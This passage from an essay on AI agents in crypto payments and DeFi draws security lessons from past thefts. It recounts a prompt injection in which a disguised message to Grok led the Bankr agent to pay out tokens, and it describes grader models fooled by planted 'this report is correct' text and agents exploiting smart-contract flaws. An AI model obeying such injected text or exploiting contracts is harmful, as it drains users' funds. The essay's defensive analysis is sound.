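v · b · V = c

At the costs in the SCONE-bench experiment, a thief would break even by taking $1,738 per flawed contract. A rescuer rewarded with 10% of the money saved would need contracts holding $17,380, and might not be paid even then, since the developers of both flawed contracts were unreachable. Only thieves and volunteers would therefore have a reason to look for flaws in contracts holding amounts between those two figures. DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes a similar argument, that attackers can profit from sums too small to justify the same effort by defenders.

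A contract that can be changed is safer, but the repair can reveal the flaw. If an upgrade has to wait in a timelock, anyone can compare the new code with the old and see which function is changing. An attacking agent could use this as a hint, and Peng and colleagues note that hints from people raised one agent's exploitation score on EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. Compound's seven-day delay was risky in 2021, when the flaw was already public. With capable agents reading every proposal, a delay of that length could expose flaws that nobody outside the team had noticed. Teams that are able to pause the affected function can reduce the risk by doing so first.

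The low patching scores matter here too. A hurried repair that stops the attack but also blocks honest users in effect pauses the contract, and one that corrupts balances could be worse than the original flaw. An AI agent can write a patch in minutes, but somebody still has to test it against everything the contract normally does.

Cheap search therefore favors attackers when the code is permanent and its owners are absent. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier sees this as supporting an old objection to smart contracts, that "a human process is actually a security feature". A bank employee can stop a strange payment even if the bank's software allows it. DeFi protocols can give people similar power, as Arbitrum did with its council, but users then have to trust those people. When an old contract gives nobody this power, depositors' only real defense is to withdraw their funds, and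 many won't hear that they should.

### A chatbot's reply that became a payment order

AI agents that control money are also targets. Bankr is an AI agent that carries out crypto trades that people request in posts on the social network X. In May 2026, it managed a wallet linked to the account of Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X. Someone sent Grok a disguised message, and Bankr treated Grok's public reply as an authorized order to pay. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. Most of the money was later returned.

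The mistake was letting Grok's account both reply to the public and authorize payments. Grok answered a stranger, as designed, and Bankr followed an instruction from an authorized account. No smart contract failed. KelpDAO's bridge had a similar weakness a month earlier, when its verifier signed a false message with a genuine key. In both cases, the system that released the money checked who had sent the instruction but not whether the payment was justified.

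A more careful chatbot might have refused to repeat the message, but as long as Bankr treated every post from Grok's account as a possible order, one bad reply to anyone on X could put the wallet at risk. A separate channel for payment orders would have been more reliable. So would a confirmation step for large payments to new recipients, although it would add friction to a service people use largely because they can trade just by posting.

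Agents that review code can also be misled by what they read. Peng and colleagues gave the AI models that grade answers in EVMbench 120 wrong audit reports, each with added text claiming that the report was correct. GPT-5 accepted four. Two newer models each accepted one, which was probably a faulty test case.

Four in 120 is a low rate for a fixed set of messages, but an attacker can keep sending new ones. If each had an independent one-in-30 chance of fooling an agent, 30 messages would have a 64% chance of fooling it at least once. An agent that controls a wallet therefore needs a payout limit that no message to the agent can change.

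## How far the lessons apply to economies of AI agents

Systems that let AI agents spend money are starting to include payout limits. DeFi's history is a better guide to these systems the more their conditions resemble DeFi's and the more their agents behave like bots.

### How AI agents pay

The most widely adopted system is x402, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's early designers set aside for pages that cost money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that small payments for web pages never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. AI agents can decide quickly under a policy set by their owner. When an agent requests paid data, the website replies with the code and a price, and the agent sends a signed stablecoin payment.

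*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers typically load an agent's wallet with stablecoins. The agent can then buy current data, security checks for code or help from a more capable model without asking a person to approve each purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) authorizes an agent's payments through signed "Mandates". Google developed it with over 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo offer a third system, the Machine Payments Protocol. According to Dune, a data company that sells through it, an agent can approve a spending limit in advance and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. OpenZeppelin (2026) distinguishes a camp that builds on open blockchain standards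 from a consortium, but large conventional companies are active in the first camp too. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are all members of the x402 foundation, which launched in July 2026.

A draft Ethereum standard called ERC-8183 handles paid jobs. The client locks the payment in a smart contract, a provider delivers the work, and an evaluator, possibly another AI agent, decides whether the contract should release the money.

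### How much money they move

Grigera Naón cites Chainalysis figures in which the total number of x402 payments on Base passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, compared with only about 1,500 in the middle of 2025. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

Estimates of the money involved depend heavily on which payments are counted. TRM Labs counted only payments that known x402 services had processed, and found about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of 26 cents per payment. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment in the same format as x402, and reports $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone, an average of about $142 per payment. Almost all of that money went through one bridge, and Bitquery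 puts the AI agents' own spending that month at about the price of a used car.

a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million for one 30-day period with about $3 million in ledger data for the same period, and less after removing trades that people made with themselves. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, so it had no obvious reason to prefer the lower figure. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn that the number of payments can't serve as a measure of adoption, because interested parties can manufacture it. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live counter with no named author, attributes 87% of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses.

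These sums are tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars in DeFi protocols. Attackers have had little to steal from agent markets, so if there have been few large thefts so far, that is weak evidence that these markets are safe.

### Six conditions compared

| Condition | DeFi | Agent payments and markets |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Anyone can trade or create a contract | Anyone can pay through x402; card networks can refuse customers |
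| Speed | From a fifth of a second to about twelve seconds | The same on a blockchain, plus the model's thinking time |
| Finality | No reversal, though some issuers can freeze coins | The same for stablecoins; customers can dispute card payments |
| Visible intentions | Many orders wait in public | Negotiations can be private, but the ledger shows past payments |
| Cheap identities | New accounts cost almost nothing | The same, unless a market checks credentials |
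| Form of the rules | Code | Code for payments, ordinary language for requests and offers |

The resemblance to decentralized finance is closest for AI agents that trade on public blockchains and weakest for those that use a card to buy from well-known shops.

Finality is a greater problem for agents that buy services than for those that trade tokens. In a DeFi swap, both sides of the exchange happen in one atomic transaction, so neither can happen without the other. Services such as searching data or writing text happen outside the blockchain, so either the buyer or the seller has to go first. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran x402's reference software on a test blockchain and introduced faults. When the seller did the work before the payment settled, the payment failed and the seller went unpaid. A buyer who paid first could receive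 nothing.

Private negotiations hide an agent's plans from rivals, but its past trades may reveal them. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, point out that an agent that moves money over a bridge to trade shows observers where it is going. They cite an average of 242 seconds for trades that rely on a bridge, long enough for others to buy first. In their simulations, moderately randomizing the agent's behavior cut its exposure to such traders by more than half, with a modest loss of profit. But the agents they model check prices at fixed intervals and calculate trade sizes from a formula, so the result applies to bots at least as much as to language models.

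Identities that cost little to create also make reputations less reliable. ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents and rating their work, lets anyone look up an agent's record. ASPERN counts almost 1.7 million registrations, of which 12% include a readable description of the agent. 38% of the ratings came from ten addresses, and 89% of the rated agents had only one rater. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback documents from this system and could match only two to confirmed payments, and neither document identified the work the agent had delivered.

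### Boundaries around agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether they were designed or arose by accident, and by their permeability, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other. They expect an accidental and highly permeable agent economy unless people intervene, and compare its danger to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused.

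A sealed economy would be useless, because agents need to buy things that people want. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold a million credits, each redeemable for a dollar, and the exchange pays out at most $50,000 a day. A thief who steals 400,000 credits would need eight days to cash them in, which leaves time to respond. But cashing in all million credits would take 20 days, so any rumor of a problem would give honest owners a reason to rush to redeem theirs.

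Morpho's separate lending pools had little direct exposure to the KelpDAO theft, which supports the idea that separation limits losses. But the theft also shows how money can get around a boundary. The attacker did not need to sell the stolen tokens because lenders accepted them as collateral. If an outside lender accepted agent credits in the same way, the thief could borrow dollars against all 400,000 at once. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that no single organization controls how permeable an economy is. Every lender and exchange would have to respect the boundary, and each could earn money by ignoring it.

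Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctioning shared resources such as computing power, with an equal budget of agent currency for each user, so that nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. This requires a way to stop one person from collecting several budgets, and they suggest proof of personhood, such as an iris scan. This would not stop people from selling their budgets, as DAO members sell votes. They also concede that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget.

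For oversight, they recommend programs that watch trades in real time, automatic holds on suspicious accounts, and human experts for the hardest cases. An automatic hold could take effect much faster than KelpDAO's team paused its contracts. But it could do harm, as Aave's automated price cap did in March 2026, and an attacker might learn to make a competitor's account look suspicious. Mistaken holds would do less damage if they expired quickly unless a person confirmed them.

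### The argument over precise rules

Allen and colleagues are more concerned with the rules that apply inside an agent market. People can leave much unsaid in a contract because they share unwritten rules, and courts or platforms can settle what the contract leaves out. A human lawyer doesn't need to be told that invented citations will harm a case. AI agents may not share all of these rules, and Allen and colleagues think agents respond less than people do to legal threats or a bad reputation. DeFi developers have tried to depend as little as possible on unwritten rules by making some harmful actions impossible and others expensive. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI agents would also benefit from markets where "the rules are well-specified and taken literally".

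One objection to literal rules is that DeFi's attackers profited from them. The contracts at Compound, Balancer and Beanstalk applied their rules exactly as written, including the mistakes. AI agents need literal rules more than other participants do, but they can now search contracts for such mistakes cheaply and may also be the best at finding them.

Precise rules are safer for limiting an agent's spending than for deciding when to pay a provider. A limit such as "spend no more than $20 a day" is easy to write and enforce, and it doesn't require defining a good purchase. Allen and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, along with automatic suspensions, because a bad reputation forms only after the damage is done. A rule for paying a provider is harder to write because it has to describe acceptable work, and a dishonest provider can meet the description without doing what the client wanted.

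Some tasks do have an exact test. Sun and colleagues used ERC-8183 to pay for calculating a document's digital fingerprint, which any computer can check. They chose cases that would expose weaknesses, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real jobs fail.

| Who decides whether to pay | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator with full discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
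| An automatic check that the evaluator must start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic check stopped payment for bad work, but honest providers could still go unpaid if the evaluator did nothing. Letting the provider start the check fixed this. No automatic check exists for a task like "write a useful market report", so a person or a model still has to judge the result.

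Precise rules are therefore most reliable when placed around the agent. Xia, Li and colleagues point out in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) that developers can formally verify a rule-based bot, but current proof systems can't do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A developer could prove that a small wallet program never pays more than $20 a day, whatever instructions it receives from the model. Shared standards for such controls are still immature. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents were final.

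### A simulated marketplace

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Magentic Marketplace to study what happens when AI agents represent both customers and businesses. They invented the customers and businesses, including people looking for Mexican food and restaurants that served it. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive proposals and pay. It didn't know in advance what each business offered or charged, and the businesses' agents didn't know the customer's budget.

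With an ideal search tool, the best models came close to the optimal result for customers. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made response speed 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality.

In DeFi, the first bot to correct a price takes the profit, so the market itself creates a race to act first. A person choosing a restaurant loses little by waiting for a second offer, but the models in the simulated marketplace favored the first one, and that bias created the race. If real agents had the same bias, a restaurant could gain more customers by answering faster than by serving better food, and businesses would spend money on speed that brought customers almost no benefit.

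The customer's agent could reduce the problem by collecting proposals for 30 seconds and then comparing them in random order. The delay matters little to someone buying dinner, but it would lose an arbitrage trader money. The experiment used invented businesses, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias may be weaker in newer ones. It still shows that a market can have harmful races even when the goods don't require speed.

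### When similar models make the same mistakes

Independently written bots can fail together if they depend on the same conditions. In MakerDAO's auctions of March 2020, many bots failed because they had set their fees too low or run out of the same currency. AI agents face these risks too, and agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses in judgment.

Suppose ten agents control separate wallets, and a misleading message has a 5% chance of fooling any one of them. The chance that it fools all ten is about one in ten trillion if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they always respond identically. The message fools half an agent on average in both cases, but only the identical agents face a serious risk of losing everything at once.

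Using different models may help less than it seems. Allen and colleagues note that messages designed to get around one model's safeguards often work on other models. Sun and colleagues asked several models to judge human-rated answers to 120 requests, and treated 72 of the answers as too poor to approve. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72. Requiring Gemma 4 E4B, a model from a different company, to agree reduced the number only to 17. Gemma caught none of Qwen's mistakes, because the other two were answers on which it had given no usable verdict. Some of these approvals may be cases where the human ratings are debatable.

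There is a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra evaluators. If n evaluators are equally likely to be wrong and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of wrong votes varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. A market can require evaluators to put down deposits that they lose if someone proves that they took a bribe. This makes buying votes more expensive, but it doesn't help when one misleading document fools all the evaluators honestly.

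None of these experiments compared AI agents with independently written bots, so they don't show which fail together more often. But a shared model gives an attacker a single target, which bots with different code don't. A shared model can also make repairs faster, since one update may fix thousands of agents, while each bot's owner has to change its code separately. When a language model judges agents' work, adding a check by a program or a person is probably more useful than adding another language model.

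### Judgment, bargaining and persuasion

A bot that copies transactions will repeat a theft as readily as an arbitrage trade. An AI agent can consider things its owner never wrote into its rules, so it might recognize the theft and refuse. This could reduce the number of copycats in an attack like the one on Nomad. It would not stop an attacker who chose a model without safeguards, and one such model may be enough to empty a contract.

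A more cautious evaluator can also withhold approval from acceptable work more often. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3.5 model approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and withheld approval from four of the 48 acceptable ones. The 9B model approved only 19 of the poor answers but withheld approval from 19 of the acceptable ones. An evaluator like the 9B model would protect clients better but leave more honest providers unpaid.

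AI agents can also bargain, whereas the bots in Ethereum's early bidding wars could only raise their bids. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two agents that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. Suppose getting the room rather than the next-best option is worth 20 coins to the first user and 60 to the second. If the agents bid against each other, the second agent wins after raising the price by 20 coins. If the second agent pays the first 10 coins to withdraw, the first user gains 10 coins and the second gains 50, but the hotel loses the extra 20. Bargaining can avoid a wasteful race, but it can also be an agreement among buyers to keep prices down, which competition law often forbids.

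Agents that bargain in ordinary language can also be talked into bad deals. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which product descriptions and opening prices influenced models' decisions, and one in which hidden instructions changed the rankings in a shopping system that used AP2. A signed payment authorization doesn't protect against this, because the agent signs it after the seller has influenced the decision.

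Suppose two agents bid for an item, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The first agent's owner values the item at 100 coins and the second's values it at 90, so the first agent should win and pay 90. If the seller's description leads both agents to bid 15 coins too much, the first still wins but pays 105, which is more than its owner values the item. If persuasion can change any bid by at most δ coins, a seller who raises all the bids equally gains up to δ. A seller who raises some bids and lowers others can make the item go to a bidder who values it up to 2δ less than the bidder who values it most. Giving the agents a standard list of facts instead of the seller's description would reduce this danger, though the list could leave out details that matter.

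An AI agent's unpredictability makes it harder for rivals to anticipate and for its owner to test. The owner of a bot can run it again on an old block and see exactly what it would have done. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so one successful test shows only that the agent can behave well. Failures are also harder to investigate, because the public ledger records an agent's payment but not the conversation that persuaded it to pay. Owners can save those conversations, but outsiders can learn from them only if the owners publish them or someone has the power to demand them.
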